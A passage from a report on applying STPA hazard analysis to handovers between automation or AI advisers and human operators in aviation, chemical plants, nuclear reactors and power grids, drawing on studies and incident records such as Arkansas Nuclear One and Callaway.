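Carvalho (2026), in *Safety in Single-Pilot Operations*, applied STPA to a smaller transfer of work. The crew would set the landing gear, flaps and ground spoilers by speaking to a voice-recognition system instead of moving levers. This is meant to reduce physical workload during approach and landing, which Carvalho says accounted for 46 per cent of fatalities from 2013 to 2022 but only 4 per cent of exposure time. The analysis covers landings with one or two pilots and takes the point of view of an aircraft manufacturer at an early stage of design.

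Carvalho lists five losses and four hazards. The hazards include an aircraft incorrectly configured for landing and an aircraft that crews from some countries or cultures cannot fully operate. The second hazard matters because a voice system has to understand different ways of speaking.

The fully worked example is an unsafe control action in which the crew gives a voice command for landing configuration when the flight deck is too noisy for the system. It leads to three loss scenarios.

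| Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The system does not inform the crew that voice commands are unavailable | The system shall inform the crew when noise makes voice commands unavailable |
| The crew wrongly believe that voice commands are available | Training shall develop the crew's ability to recognise when they are unavailable |
| The crew know that voice commands are unavailable but keep trying | Training shall discourage persistence, and procedures shall state what to do instead |

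The alternative could be to use the levers at once or, in a critical situation, to abandon the landing and go around. Carvalho also covered speech patterns, conflicting voices, speed limits and badly timed commands. The reviewers included a commercial pilot and two flight-deck operations engineers, but Carvalho leaves experiments for future studies.

The unsafe control action in this example does not quite identify the danger, because giving a voice command that the system cannot pick up does no harm if the crew then moves the levers in time. A second entry, "the crew does not configure the aircraft by hand when voice commands are unavailable", would lead more directly to the handover. It would also prompt the analyst to ask how late the system can fail and still leave the crew time to move the levers. This question is more pressing because noise from alarms may interfere with voice commands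 just when a lone pilot most needs them.

### What researchers found without STPA

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a separate assessment of reduced crews from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The assessment produced two reports in June 2025, and neither lists STPA among its methods.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines flights on which one pilot rests during part of the cruise. The researchers first described how two-pilot crews handle scenarios such as a fuel leak, a medical emergency or a deviation from the target speed, then worked out what would change with one pilot at the controls. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two experiments, one in an A320 simulator and one in an A350 simulator.

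In the experiments, one pilot could be away from the flight deck for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and a briefing before returning to duty. If something went wrong during this time, the pilot flying had to call the other back. Crews then struggled to work as a team again, partly because the returning pilot had just woken up and partly because they had missed so much of the flight. The researchers had not given crews a specific briefing procedure, so a good one might have helped.

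Earlier research found that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The proposed procedure required the waking pilot to wait before taking part in decisions, but most participants found this hard to follow. Several called a fixed waiting time artificial, and it seemed especially unrealistic when the resting pilot was the captain. Although the rule appears safe, people are likely to break it in the emergency it was written for.

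The experiments found no effect of sleep inertia on performance, and crews handled an engine fire equally well with or without an interrupted rest. However, few pilots took part. The resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the result is weak evidence of how a pilot who wakes to an engine fire would perform.

Being alone also caused problems. In the sleep and fatigue experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was resting, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

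*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) examines flights with one pilot from take-off to landing. It draws on published research, information about small aircraft and the project's earlier results. A slow or incomplete transfer of control from an incapacitated pilot to the automation is most likely to end in an accident when the aircraft is close to the ground. The report therefore calls for almost instantaneous detection of incapacitation and for an aircraft that can fly and land by itself.

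The two reports share many of the concerns in the STPA studies:

| Concern | STPA studies | Reports for EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting incapacitation | Health monitoring is too immature | No available instrument detects every kind; in one study a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average |
| Data link | Its loss can leave only an automatic landing; Revell and colleagues assume it is perfect | Its security and reliability are unresolved |
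| Ground pilot | May be busy with other aircraft | May be bored, then suddenly overloaded |
| Loss of cabin pressure | A ground pilot keeps a clear head | A sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake and put on a mask |
| Deliberate crash | Schmid and Stanton model two | The cruise report's security scenario covers bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers |
| Sleep inertia and toilet breaks | Not examined as causes of a bad takeover | Both are major obstacles |

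STPA was therefore not necessary for finding the main problems. Unlike the STPA studies, the EASA project also provided evidence of how pilots behaved and how long recovery might take. An STPA analyst could use figures such as the 35 minutes and the 15 seconds to set time limits for a takeover. However, the reports do not trace each concern to a particular control action and requirement, which would make it harder for a designer to see what to change.

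The methods can't be compared fairly here because the STPA studies looked at a few emergencies with a ground pilot, while the larger EASA project mostly studied flights with a colleague resting on board. The work was also not fully independent. Schmid worked at the German Aerospace Centre, which took part in the EASA project, and the second report cites an earlier paper Schmid co-wrote on the remote co-pilot idea.

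Both reports conclude that serious problems remain. Rutten and colleagues found that researchers cannot currently show that the cruise version is as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA accepts this for current cockpits and wants the benefits of any new "smart cockpit" technology demonstrated in normal two-pilot flying first. That would also give researchers operating data before anyone relies on the technology to replace a pilot. ALPA, a pilots' union that campaigns against the change, reported in *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) that the push had stalled, after earlier talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026.

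### What single-pilot flying has already shown

Pilots already fly some small jets alone, including the Cessna Citation 525 and the HondaJet. Rutten and colleagues report US accident data from the 1980s on pilot incapacitation. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and in each one the other pilot landed safely.

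The comparison is limited because charter aircraft differ from airliners in more than the number of pilots, and the data are too old to show how well today's automation would perform. Some small aircraft now have a system that can land them if a passenger presses a button or if it determines that the pilot can no longer fly. Rutten and colleagues could not establish how it determines this, which an analyst would need to know to judge the fallback trigger.

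Regulators have tightened the rules on one-pilot jets in at least one case. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation 500-series jets. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* that the change affects about 1,250 aircraft.

Airline pilots also have some experience of handing over to a colleague who has been resting. Under European guidance, one pilot in a two-person crew may rest for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover and a briefing. The other pilot flies alone in the meantime. This is the closest existing practice to the cruise concept, but the rests planned under that concept are much longer, so the returning pilot has a longer period to catch up on.

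### AI in air traffic control

AI now advises staff in working air traffic facilities. On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using a tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routing and Trajectories) for the three main airports around Washington. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, SMART combines about 200 streams of data to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather. It can recommend different routes to avoid delays. Kavi and Demirjian (2026), in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*, report that the $875 million system is due to cover the whole country by 2028 and that officials stress it will not replace human operators.

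SMART only gives advice, so it has no control to hand over, but managers could still come to depend on it. Suppose they follow its recommendations all afternoon and it stops working during a thunderstorm. They would have to take over planning for traffic they had rerouted on its advice, perhaps without knowing why it had recommended those routes. An analyst could treat this as a handover of a task and ask what record of its recommendations the managers would need.

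Larwood and colleagues analysed a hypothetical landing-sequence AI that also only gives advice, so their work cannot show how well controllers would take over from an AI that had been directing traffic. Operating experience with SMART may eventually show how people use such advice, but by early December 2026 the system had been in service for less than three months.

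## Applications in the process industries

Most refineries and chemical works that install an AI system will already have done a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), so an analyst who proposes STPA has to explain what it would add.

### How a HAZOP works

The British company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s. In a HAZOP study, a team of specialists divides the plant's piping diagrams into sections. In each section they combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. "No" and "flow" in a cooling-water line, for example, give the deviation "no cooling-water flow". The team then asks what could cause it, what it would lead to and what protection the plant needs.

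In *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, Rodríguez and Díaz describe the method as simple, intuitive and systematic. They also say that it is slow and expensive, rarely covers human and organisational factors, and cannot assess hazards that come from interactions between parts of a plant.

*Assessment of Hazard Analysis and Implementation of STPA in Process Industry* (Chahal and Mohammed, 2019) describes a conflict between two protection systems at a terminal that loads liquefied natural gas onto ships. In an emergency, valves at the loading arm close within five seconds. This raises the pressure in the pipeline, so a surge protection system opens a dump valve and lets the liquid into a drum. In one incident the drum filled almost at once. Its high-level protection then closed the valves upstream of the dump valve, which cut off the pressure relief even though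 both systems were working as designed.

Chahal and Mohammed, who work for the engineering contractor Fluor Canada, say that a conventional HAZOP could not have found this. That may be too strong. A team considering "more level" in the drum could also ask what else closing those valves would do, though HAZOP doesn't prompt them to ask that. In an STPA control structure, both protections would have arrows to valves on the same line, and an analyst would have to ask when closing one of them is unsafe. Chahal and Mohammed did not carry out an STPA, so their case is better evidence of a gap in HAZOP than of STPA's ability to fill it.

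HAZOP can also make a later takeover harder. According to Chahal and Mohammed, most of a plant's alarms come from HAZOP teams who think an extra one would be good to have, and later reviews delete most of them. Any needless alarms that remain will compete with a takeover request for the operator's attention.

### One reactor, 64 combinations

Rodríguez and Díaz applied STPA to a batch reactor that makes a polymer. A monomer and an initiator flow in and react, and cooling water removes the heat. A control loop adjusts the water valve to hold the temperature.

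They found "given" and "not given" too crude for a valve that can be partly open, so they used four states: the right amount, too much, too little and none. (Leveson and Thomas's later handbook covers wrong amounts under "given".) With four states for the water and four for each ingredient, the table has 64 rows. In the 18 hazardous rows, both ingredients are flowing in and the reactor gets too little water or none.

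The HAZOP entry for "no cooling-water flow" lists a possible temperature rise. The STPA table adds that the temperature will not rise if either ingredient is missing, which suggests closing the feeds if the water valve does not open. This is useful, but the table does not distinguish between "no feed" and "no ingredient". A batch reactor may already contain plenty of both ingredients, which would keep reacting after the feeds were closed. An operator who took over and trusted the table could believe that the reactor was safe while it was still heating up.

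The tables also grow quickly. A second reactor, with five controlled valves, needed 243 rows even with only three states for each valve.

Rodríguez and Díaz compared STPA directly with HAZOP on an oil vaporiser, a worked example in the international HAZOP standard. Both methods linked low oil flow to overheating. The HAZOP produced a recommendation for a low-flow alarm, while the STPA table also identified the nearest safe state, which the plant could reach by closing a valve. Rodríguez and Díaz call STPA a "superset of HAZOP" for the situations they studied. However, the STPA table had no row for water getting into the oil, a possibility the HAZOP had covered under the guide words "other than".

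Their analysis covers only the equipment and its control loops. They leave operators, alarms and supervision to a future paper, so the analysis includes neither the person who would have to respond to the low-flow alarm nor any handover.

### Texas City

Leveson uses the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery to argue that a search for component failures misses too much. Few of the causes were random breakdowns. The refinery's emergency relief system could not handle the large release of liquid from an overfilled tower. Alarms and level sensors were out of order because managers had put off maintenance. Operators had inadequate procedures and a control board that did not give them accurate information, and trailers stood too close to the hazardous unit.

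Leveson also looks at why the conditions persisted. Managers gave short-term profit priority over process safety and did not welcome reports of problems. Company audits had identified serious risks, but nobody acted on them. An STPA can include these causes because managers appear in the control structure as controllers.

No AI was involved, but the same conditions would undermine a handover. An AI that relied on the broken level sensors would have had the same false readings as the operators, so it might not have requested help. Leveson worked from causes that investigators had already published, so this example does not show that STPA would have prevented the explosion. A HAZOP team would also normally consider "more level" in a tower, but would be less likely to ask why an operator might keep filling it.

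### HAZOP and STPA on the same plant

Better evidence comes from a fertiliser plant, where Jamal and colleagues compared STPA with HAZOP in 2022. Leveson, who summarises the study, calls it the most scientific comparison available. The system they studied removed carbon dioxide from a gas stream and had both automatic and human controls. An experienced HAZOP team studied it before it went into operation and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because the design did not cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, tripped. The HAZOP had not identified the need for this cutoff.

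A separate team then applied STPA, using only information available before the plant started up and without knowing about the fire. The team had less than half the people and time that the HAZOP team had, and knew the plant less well. They still identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that the plant later needed.

Both methods found problems such as blocked valves. According to Leveson, the HAZOP did not adequately consider several things that matter in a handover:

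- operators' wrong assumptions about the automation
- automatic changes of mode that could confuse them
- feedback that a controller needs but does not get
- conflicting commands from several controllers, such as an automatic trip that coincides with an operator's command to open a valve

The result is impressive, but it comes from a single system where HAZOP was already known to have missed something important. A fair test would also include plants where HAZOP had caught the main problem, to see whether STPA caught it too. Leveson does not say how many of the 436 HAZOP actions the STPA team missed. Leveson notes that earlier comparisons tended to have the opposite bias, toward HAZOP, because they compared experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners.

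### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a design for an AI adviser and cites STPA. The adviser is for operators who watch from a remote control room while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a closed space on board, it can burn once it reaches about 4 per cent of the air. An emergency shutdown then stops the refuelling automatically. The AI is meant to warn operators earlier, so they can avoid the shutdown.

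Seven small neural networks first estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts the hydrogen concentration at each point in the space. If the forecast approaches the limit, the AI recommends a step such as ventilating the space or refuelling more slowly, and the operator decides whether to take it. The shutdown system uses conventional logic and works regardless of what the AI predicts.

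STPA's influence on this design is hard to trace. Flehmig and colleagues describe STPA as a technique for designing safe systems and present their own system as a control structure, but they list no unsafe control actions or loss scenarios. They base the separation between the AI and the shutdown mainly on an international technical report about AI and functional safety. A full STPA would probably have included the entry *the operator does not slow the refuelling when hydrogen is building up towards the limit*.

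The test results already show one cause of that action. The first stage severely underestimates leaks above one gram per second because its training data included few large leaks, so the forecast is too low when the danger is greatest. The AI's estimate is also fixed after ten seconds, so it would not change if the leak grew.

The display is designed to show operators a map of the expected concentration and another of its uncertainty. Flehmig and colleagues compared versions of the model and rejected one whose narrow ranges often missed the measured value, since an operator might trust a range that was tight but wrong. The version they chose gives ranges that are too wide. Its 95 per cent ranges contained 99 per cent of the measurements, and its 50 per cent ranges contained 88 per cent.

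These cautious ranges may be too wide to help. The 95 per cent range spanned 12.8 percentage points of hydrogen on average, so an operator could see a forecast range running from harmless levels to far above the 4 per cent limit. Many of the test readings were well above the limit. The ranges may be narrower near it, where an operator would have to decide, but Flehmig and colleagues do not report the width there.

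The data came from 22 experiments and 10 computer simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long, not from a ship. The complete system was wrong by an average of 2.5 percentage points on leaks it had not been trained on. Two safeguards still need to be built, one to reject bad sensor data and one to flag unfamiliar conditions. No operators took part, so it is unknown whether they would understand the uncertainty map or act on it in time.

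### AI advice in a simulated control room

Researchers in Italy and Ireland, with partners elsewhere in Europe, have tested AI advice on people in a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The simulator has 80 possible alarms. The experiments measured some of the things that analysts assume in STPA scenarios, though they were not STPA studies.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe the whole experiment. It had 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups. Two groups used paper procedures, one with the alarms ranked by priority and one without. The third had procedures on a screen, and the fourth had those procedures plus an AI adviser. Each person had an hour of training and then an hour to work through three scenarios:

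1. The automatic control of a tank's pressure fails, and the participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The nitrogen valve itself fails. The participant has to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A temperature control fails and cannot be repaired from the control room. The participant has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while many alarms sound.

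The AI identified the fault and recommended what to do. In the first scenario, for example, it advised switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared the 25 people who had the AI with the 23 who had only the screen procedures. The table gives average times in seconds for the 21 people in each group with usable data. "Reaction" is mainly the time to switch from automatic to manual, and "response" is the time to act on the fault, such as by entering the right setting.

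| Scenario | Reaction, no AI | Reaction, with AI | Response, no AI | Response, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2. Nitrogen valve | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3. Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

Reaction times in the first two scenarios, and response time in the second, differed by more than chance would easily explain. The other three differences might be due to chance. In the third scenario, overall performance was no better with the AI.

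In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed what appear to be the same two groups. They found that people with the AI became less accurate and reported a heavier load during alarm floods. That is a serious limitation, because operators most need help when they are overloaded.

The AI had a small effect on workload. Mietkiewicz and colleagues say in their summary that it reduced workload, but overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ. Participants with the AI did report less frustration.

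Amazu and colleagues also watched what people did with the AI's advice. Several did not notice it at first, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the ordinary procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

### Did the advice weaken people's understanding?

If an AI adviser does the diagnosis, the operator may never build the mental model needed to take over. The formaldehyde results seem to support this, but they are mixed. Participants answered questions during each scenario, and those with the AI scored lower on situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. When participants rated their own awareness afterwards, the groups did not differ. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that awareness rose with the AI, but their results show lower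 scores.

The questions themselves are a problem because two of the three that Amazu and colleagues list were different for the AI group. People without the AI had to say which alarm needed checking first and why, while people with it had to say what the AI's suggestion was about. Researchers could also ask the AI group their first question after two minutes, compared with about six for many of the others, so the AI group had less time to understand the situation.

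Everyone answered the same third question, about what would change in the plant as a result of their actions. The AI group apparently scored lower on this too, so the different wording probably does not explain the whole gap. But Abbas and colleagues also found that people who followed the AI's advice more closely tended to have higher awareness scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that following advice reduces understanding. Perhaps more capable participants both followed the advice and scored well, or perhaps people who had read the suggestion carefully found it easier to answer questions about it.

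The experiments therefore give weak support to the claim that AI advice can leave people with a poorer mental model. They provide much less evidence about taking control back from an AI. In the first two scenarios, people took over from a conventional controller, with the AI there to help. The AI shortened the time to switch to manual by almost three minutes in the first scenario and by more than three in the second. When an AI hands over because it has failed, the operator may have no advice, or advice that is wrong but stated with confidence. Two hours in a simulator also cannot show how relying on an AI for years affects people's skills.

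To test this, researchers would need a scenario in which participants follow the AI for a while and then either lose access to it or start getting wrong advice without warning. A second group, working without the AI from the start, would face the same fault, and researchers would ask both groups the same questions at the same moments.

Abbas and colleagues have also tried to predict when a participant is about to fail. Their model uses alarms, process readings and the person's actions on the screen, and it was 95.8 per cent accurate in the scenario with many alarms. They suggest that the system could then offer to take over part of the recovery. An AI could also use such predictions to judge whether an operator is ready for a handover. The control structure for the running example has no feedback of this kind. But the model would need testing on experienced operators, and a false alarm could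 prompt the AI to interrupt someone who was coping well.

### What a plant study would need to record

Very few published STPA studies appear to address AI handover in operating chemical plants, and none of those above does. Chahal and Mohammed suggest that STPA in general has spread slowly in the industry because regulators and certifying bodies expect assessments under existing standards, and because the contractors who design the plants do not operate them. Leveson says scientific evaluation of STPA in the process industry is only beginning.

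A useful study would start with an STPA of the handover, completed before the AI goes into service. Researchers could then check which real problems the analysts had predicted and which they had missed. For each handover, they would need to record:

- when the trigger appeared, when the request arrived, when the operator accepted, when the operator entered the first new setting, and when the plant responded
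- how much cooling or other safety margin was left when control passed
- whether the operator, the AI and the conventional controller agreed about who was in control
- what the operator believed about the plant and the AI, which France's questions could help to establish
- what other alarms and tasks the operator was dealing with
- which version of the AI was running, and when the operator had last controlled the process by hand

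The plant's logs could supply most of this, but not what the operator believed. Someone would have to ask the operator soon afterwards, and operators would have to trust that their answers would not be used against them.

Researchers would also have to look for handovers that should have happened but did not. If the AI misses a trigger, the log will contain no handover request, so researchers would have to search the process data for periods when the plant came close to a limit while the AI stayed in control. Takeovers from conventional controllers at the same plant would provide a baseline. Without one, researchers might attribute slow responses to the AI when operators there had always taken that long.

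## Applications in nuclear plants and power grids

US nuclear plants must report automatic reactor shutdowns to the regulator, the NRC, so the public record sometimes shows what people said and did during a transfer of control. Two events from that record are useful here, although neither involved AI. The first was a mishandled transfer from automatic to manual control. In the second, people were in control throughout, but the reactor changed state without a command from anyone.

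### Half a transfer at Arkansas Nuclear One

Mascherona and colleagues used this 2010 event as their example of a bad takeover. Entergy, the company that operated the plant, described the event in *Automatic Reactor Protection System Actuation that Resulted in a Reactor Trip* (2010).

The reactor had just restarted after refuelling and was holding at about 19.5 per cent of full power, based on its heat output. Its neutron detectors read about 30 per cent because staff had set them high for low-power tests. Technicians had to adjust them down to match the heat-based figure.

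The control system used the detector readings to decide when to move the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction when inserted and speed it up when withdrawn. The procedure therefore required operators to first put two control stations in manual, the one that set the power demand and the one that moved the rods. The lead technician told an operator that they were ready to place "the ICS" (the integrated control system) in manual, and the operator replied that it was in manual. The power-demand station was, but the rod station was still in automatic.

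The technicians finished the first of four detector channels and started on the second. When one of them turned a test switch, the control system received a signal that power was far below its target, and it withdrew rods for 38 seconds. Indicated power rose from 30 to 49.55 per cent, the coolant's temperature and pressure rose, and the protection system shut the reactor down. True power was probably nearer 32 per cent, if the channel that registered the peak was still reading high in the same proportion.

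Entergy judged the risk to the public and the fuel to be insignificant, and its report lists no failed component. The protection system required two channels to trip. One tripped on the neutron reading, and another, which the technicians had just adjusted to read lower, tripped on coolant pressure. A system that measured only neutrons might have acted later.

The NRC described the 2003 Callaway event to other plants in an information notice in January 2011. A draft circulated in *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event* (Beaulieu, 2010) says that events moved too fast for the operators to finish diagnosing the problem and respond. Training them to take over faster would therefore have been a weak remedy.

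### The event as unsafe control actions

If the hazard is "reactor power or coolant pressure exceeds its limit", an analyst could write two entries:

- **UCA-N1:** Operator does not put the rod station in manual before technicians disturb the power reading it uses, while the reactor is running.
- **UCA-N2:** Technician starts adjusting the detectors while the rod station is in automatic and the reactor is running.

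The second is easy to miss because technicians rarely appear in a control structure. They don't operate the reactor, but here they changed the feedback the automation was acting on. The diagram for the running example has the same gap, with no arrow for a technician who recalibrates the water-flow meter while the AI is in control.

Thomas's four classes separate the possible causes of UCA-N1:

| Where the trouble starts | Possible scenario | Does it fit the event? |
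|---|---|---|
| Controller | The panel shows the rod station in automatic, but the operator thinks the request concerns only the power-demand station | Possibly; the report does not say what the operator believed |
| Feedback | The request does not name the rod station, so the operator does not learn that it has to change | Yes; the technician did not read out the step as written |
| Control path | The operator selects manual, but the command does not reach the rod station | No; the operator did not select manual there |
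| Controlled process | The rod station receives the command but stays in automatic | No, for the same reason |

Entergy names failure to follow procedures as the main cause. The technician should have read the step word for word, and the operator should have checked the station and had a colleague check it too. The company responded with staff meetings, extra oversight in the control room, interim guidance and training.

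These measures might well improve the conversation, but the plant would still depend on it. Technicians normally did this job twice a week, and people tend to shorten the wording of a routine task. An analyst using STPA would also consider an interlock that keeps the test switch from affecting the rods unless the rod station is in manual. The control system could also hold the rods still when one detector channel suddenly disagrees with the rest. Either change would need its own analysis, since a control system that ignores sudden changes could also ignore a real one.

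A second person's check can fail too. Beaulieu's draft describes a 2008 event at River Bend, another US plant, where an operator read out the wrong target from the plan and withdrew six control rods to position 24 instead of 20. A colleague was there to check each move but couldn't easily see the plan because it was on the operator's lap. The colleague caught the mistake during the seventh withdrawal. A control structure diagram would need an arrow to the checker from the plan as well as one from the operator.

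At Diablo Canyon in 2009, operators began reducing power using a draft plan they had practised in a simulator, though a manager had since approved a revised one. The incoming shift's leaders had not looked at the approved version. Two hours later, an operator noticed that the plant was not behaving as it had in the simulator and asked about it. No harm resulted, but an operator could make a similar mistake after practising with one version of an AI and taking over from the next version.

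The ambiguity at Arkansas could easily arise in the running example. Under incremental control, the operator takes over the water first and the catalyst later. For the minute or so in between, "we're in manual" is true only of the water. Messages about the handover should name the flow, and a technician about to work on a meter should be able to see which controller is using it.

### Did the Callaway operators notice?

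On 21 October 2003, operators at the Callaway plant in Missouri were reducing power because electrical equipment had failed. They hoped to hold the reactor at low power while electricians tried to repair the equipment. However, a reactor whose power was recently reduced builds up xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons and so slows the reaction.

Lawrence Criscione, a former Callaway operator who became an NRC engineer, reconstructed what happened from plant data. Drey (2013), a board member of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, sent Criscione's paper to the NRC's chairman with a list of questions. These are the main times:

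| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:36 | Operators stop reducing power at about 9 per cent, and the coolant temperature starts to fall |
| 10:13 | They shut off the turbine to bring the temperature back up |
| 10:18 | The nuclear reaction can no longer sustain itself |
| 11:25 | A detector for very low power switches on, and an alarm sounds |
| 12:05 | Operators begin inserting the control rods |

The reactor had shut itself down, and the control rods did not move for another 107 minutes. Criscione argues that for the first 67 of those minutes the operators did not know the reaction had stopped. The operators testified that they knew and were busy with more urgent tasks, and the plant's owner still maintained this in 2012.

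Criscione writes that the NRC shares his view, but the agency's public statements were more cautious. Oxford (2011), in *Followup to the October 2003 Incident at Callaway Nuclear Plant*, quotes an NRC official's reply that the low-power detector had likely alerted the operators. This implies, but does not state, that they had not known about the shutdown earlier. The claim that the operators failed to notice the shutdown is therefore plausible but disputed.

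There is better evidence that the operators misunderstood the falling temperature beforehand. They blamed drain valves on the steam lines and tried to close them. Criscione (2010) sent a colleague extracts of a letter in which the NRC concluded that the cause was xenon and that the operators had not recognised how the reactor was responding. The NRC also wrote that the delay in inserting the rods was inconsistent with good awareness of the plant but was not an unsafe condition.

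The instruments help explain how a crew could miss a shutdown. In a draft article attached to *May 27th meeting in Marty's office* (Collins and Criscione, 2011), Criscione points out that radioactive decay and the coolant pumps were still producing heat equal to about 1.75 per cent of full power. The power reading based on heat therefore levelled off while the nuclear reaction continued to die away. Another set of detectors showed the decline, but Criscione thought they were better designed for a start-up than a shutdown. The most sensitive detectors were off because they would burn out at normal power.

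### Why it matters what the operators knew

Criscione wanted the NRC's information notice to state whether the operators had noticed the reactor shutdown. The draft did not, so he formally objected in *Non-Concurrence Process*. He argued that the notice should discuss the instruments if the operators had missed the shutdown, or why they left the control rods out if they had known about it.

The NRC declined to change the draft. Its reply was that other plants needed to know what the operators did, not what they thought, and that any role the instruments had played was speculative. That is a defensible position for a short notice about events that had already happened. For a designer, though, Criscione's distinction is the important one, because it separates a feedback problem from a controller problem. Take this entry:

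**UCA-N3:** Operator does not insert the control rods soon after the reaction has stopped by itself.

An operator might delay inserting the control rods because they don't know that the reaction has stopped, or because they know but put other tasks first. Both explanations are credible, so an analyst would list both. In the first case, the plant needs a clearer indication that the reaction has stopped. In the second, a new display won't help, but a time limit for inserting the rods might, since the procedures at Callaway set none.

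The delay matters because xenon decays, so a reactor that depends on it to stay shut down could eventually restart. Beaulieu's draft mentions an earlier case in which a reactor restarted unexpectedly. Its operators had begun inserting the rods, then put off inserting the rest while they changed shifts.

The draft also criticises the training because the crew had practised for this shutdown, but not for operation below 10 per cent power or for what followed once the turbine was off. The plant's first review of the event did not identify the unusual way the reactor had shut down, which delayed the lessons. Criscione reports that a very similar shutdown at Callaway in June 2005 led to the loss of 31 hours of generation, and thinks the plant's 2007 procedure changes would probably have prevented it.

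Something similar could happen in the running example. If the reaction stopped while the reactor was still hot, an operator who had only a temperature reading might keep adding catalyst.

### Information between departments and on screens

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have applied STAMP to information automation, software that gathers and passes on information about a plant but doesn't operate its equipment. They first used CAST to analyze an incident in which someone unintentionally started an emergency diesel generator, which supplies power if the plant loses its normal source. They found that people felt pressure to keep to a schedule, which exposed weak coordination within and between departments. They then used STPA to work out what a better information system would have to do.

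The generator incident partly resembles Arkansas, where maintenance and operations staff each knew only part of the situation. It suggests that the modelled control structure should include more than the control room. An AI that summarises maintenance work for operators could leave out the one job that affects a handover, and operators reading a summary that seemed complete would have little reason to look for it. The Idaho work is only indirect evidence about AI, since it starts from a single conventional incident and moves on to a system that had not yet been designed.

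Information can also go wrong on its way to the operator's screen. *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (Chen, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) examines the digital displays and controls that operators use when a reactor has to shut down. Chen and colleagues start from the premise that a digital interface, like the older equipment it replaces, needs diversity, meaning different ways of doing the same job. They point out that redundant systems often share a similar design. A second copy protects against a broken screen, but a software fault may affect both copies at once.

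Suppose four screens run the same program, and the program stops marking old data as old. An operator who suspects one screen and checks the other three will find that they all match. The running example had a similar problem with a shared flow meter, but here the sensors could all be working, and a better meter would not help.

This kind of fault gets too little attention when analysts focus on commands, as step 3 and HAZCADS both do, because they then consider false displays only when asking why an operator acted wrongly. To compensate, they can go through the feedback arrows one at a time and ask what would happen if every screen showed the same wrong value.

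During a handover, the takeover request and the most important readings should therefore reach operators by a route that doesn't depend on the AI's software or the main displays. At the reactor, this could be a hard-wired alarm and a simple temperature gauge. The gauge and the screens will sometimes show different temperatures, so operators need a rule about which to trust while they find out why.

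### AI advice for grid operators

Grid operators have to keep the current in each power line within a safe limit. If a line fails, its power immediately shifts to other lines, which may then overload. Operators can relieve a line by paying power stations to change their output, or by changing how lines connect at substations so that power takes a different route. Changing the connections is usually cheaper, but there are far too many combinations for a person to check them all.

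TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, has developed a tool called GridOptions that looks for switching actions that could relieve overloads forecast for the next day. It offers these to the operators, who decide what to do. GridOptions is therefore advisory, like the FAA's SMART tool for air traffic, and the task of finding a plan can pass back to the operators.

No STPA of GridOptions appears to have been published. The entries below only illustrate how one might begin, and they don't describe known faults in the tool. The hazard is **H-G**, "a line carries more current than it safely can".

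- **UCA-G1:** Operator carries out a recommended switching action when a line that the recommendation relies on is out of service [H-G].
- **UCA-G2:** Operator does not look for other measures when the tool offers no option that would relieve a line approaching its limit [H-G].
- **UCA-G3:** Operator starts planning without the tool too late to prevent an overload, after the tool has stopped updating [H-G].

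UCA-G1 could happen because a day-ahead plan goes out of date. Suppose the tool recommends an action in the afternoon and a line fails overnight. The morning shift finds the recommendation still on the list, but the person who understood its assumptions has gone home. The designers could have the tool show which lines each option depends on and require a fresh calculation just before any switching. A tester could take one of those lines out of service in a simulator and check whether the old option disappears or carries a warning.

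In UCA-G2, the operator may take an empty list to mean that nothing can be done. The tool may have searched only for switching actions, in which case paying a power station to reduce its output could still work. "No switching option found" would be a better message than "no options found". An operator who has had good options from the tool every day for a year may also have lost the habit of looking further, which a change of wording won't fix.

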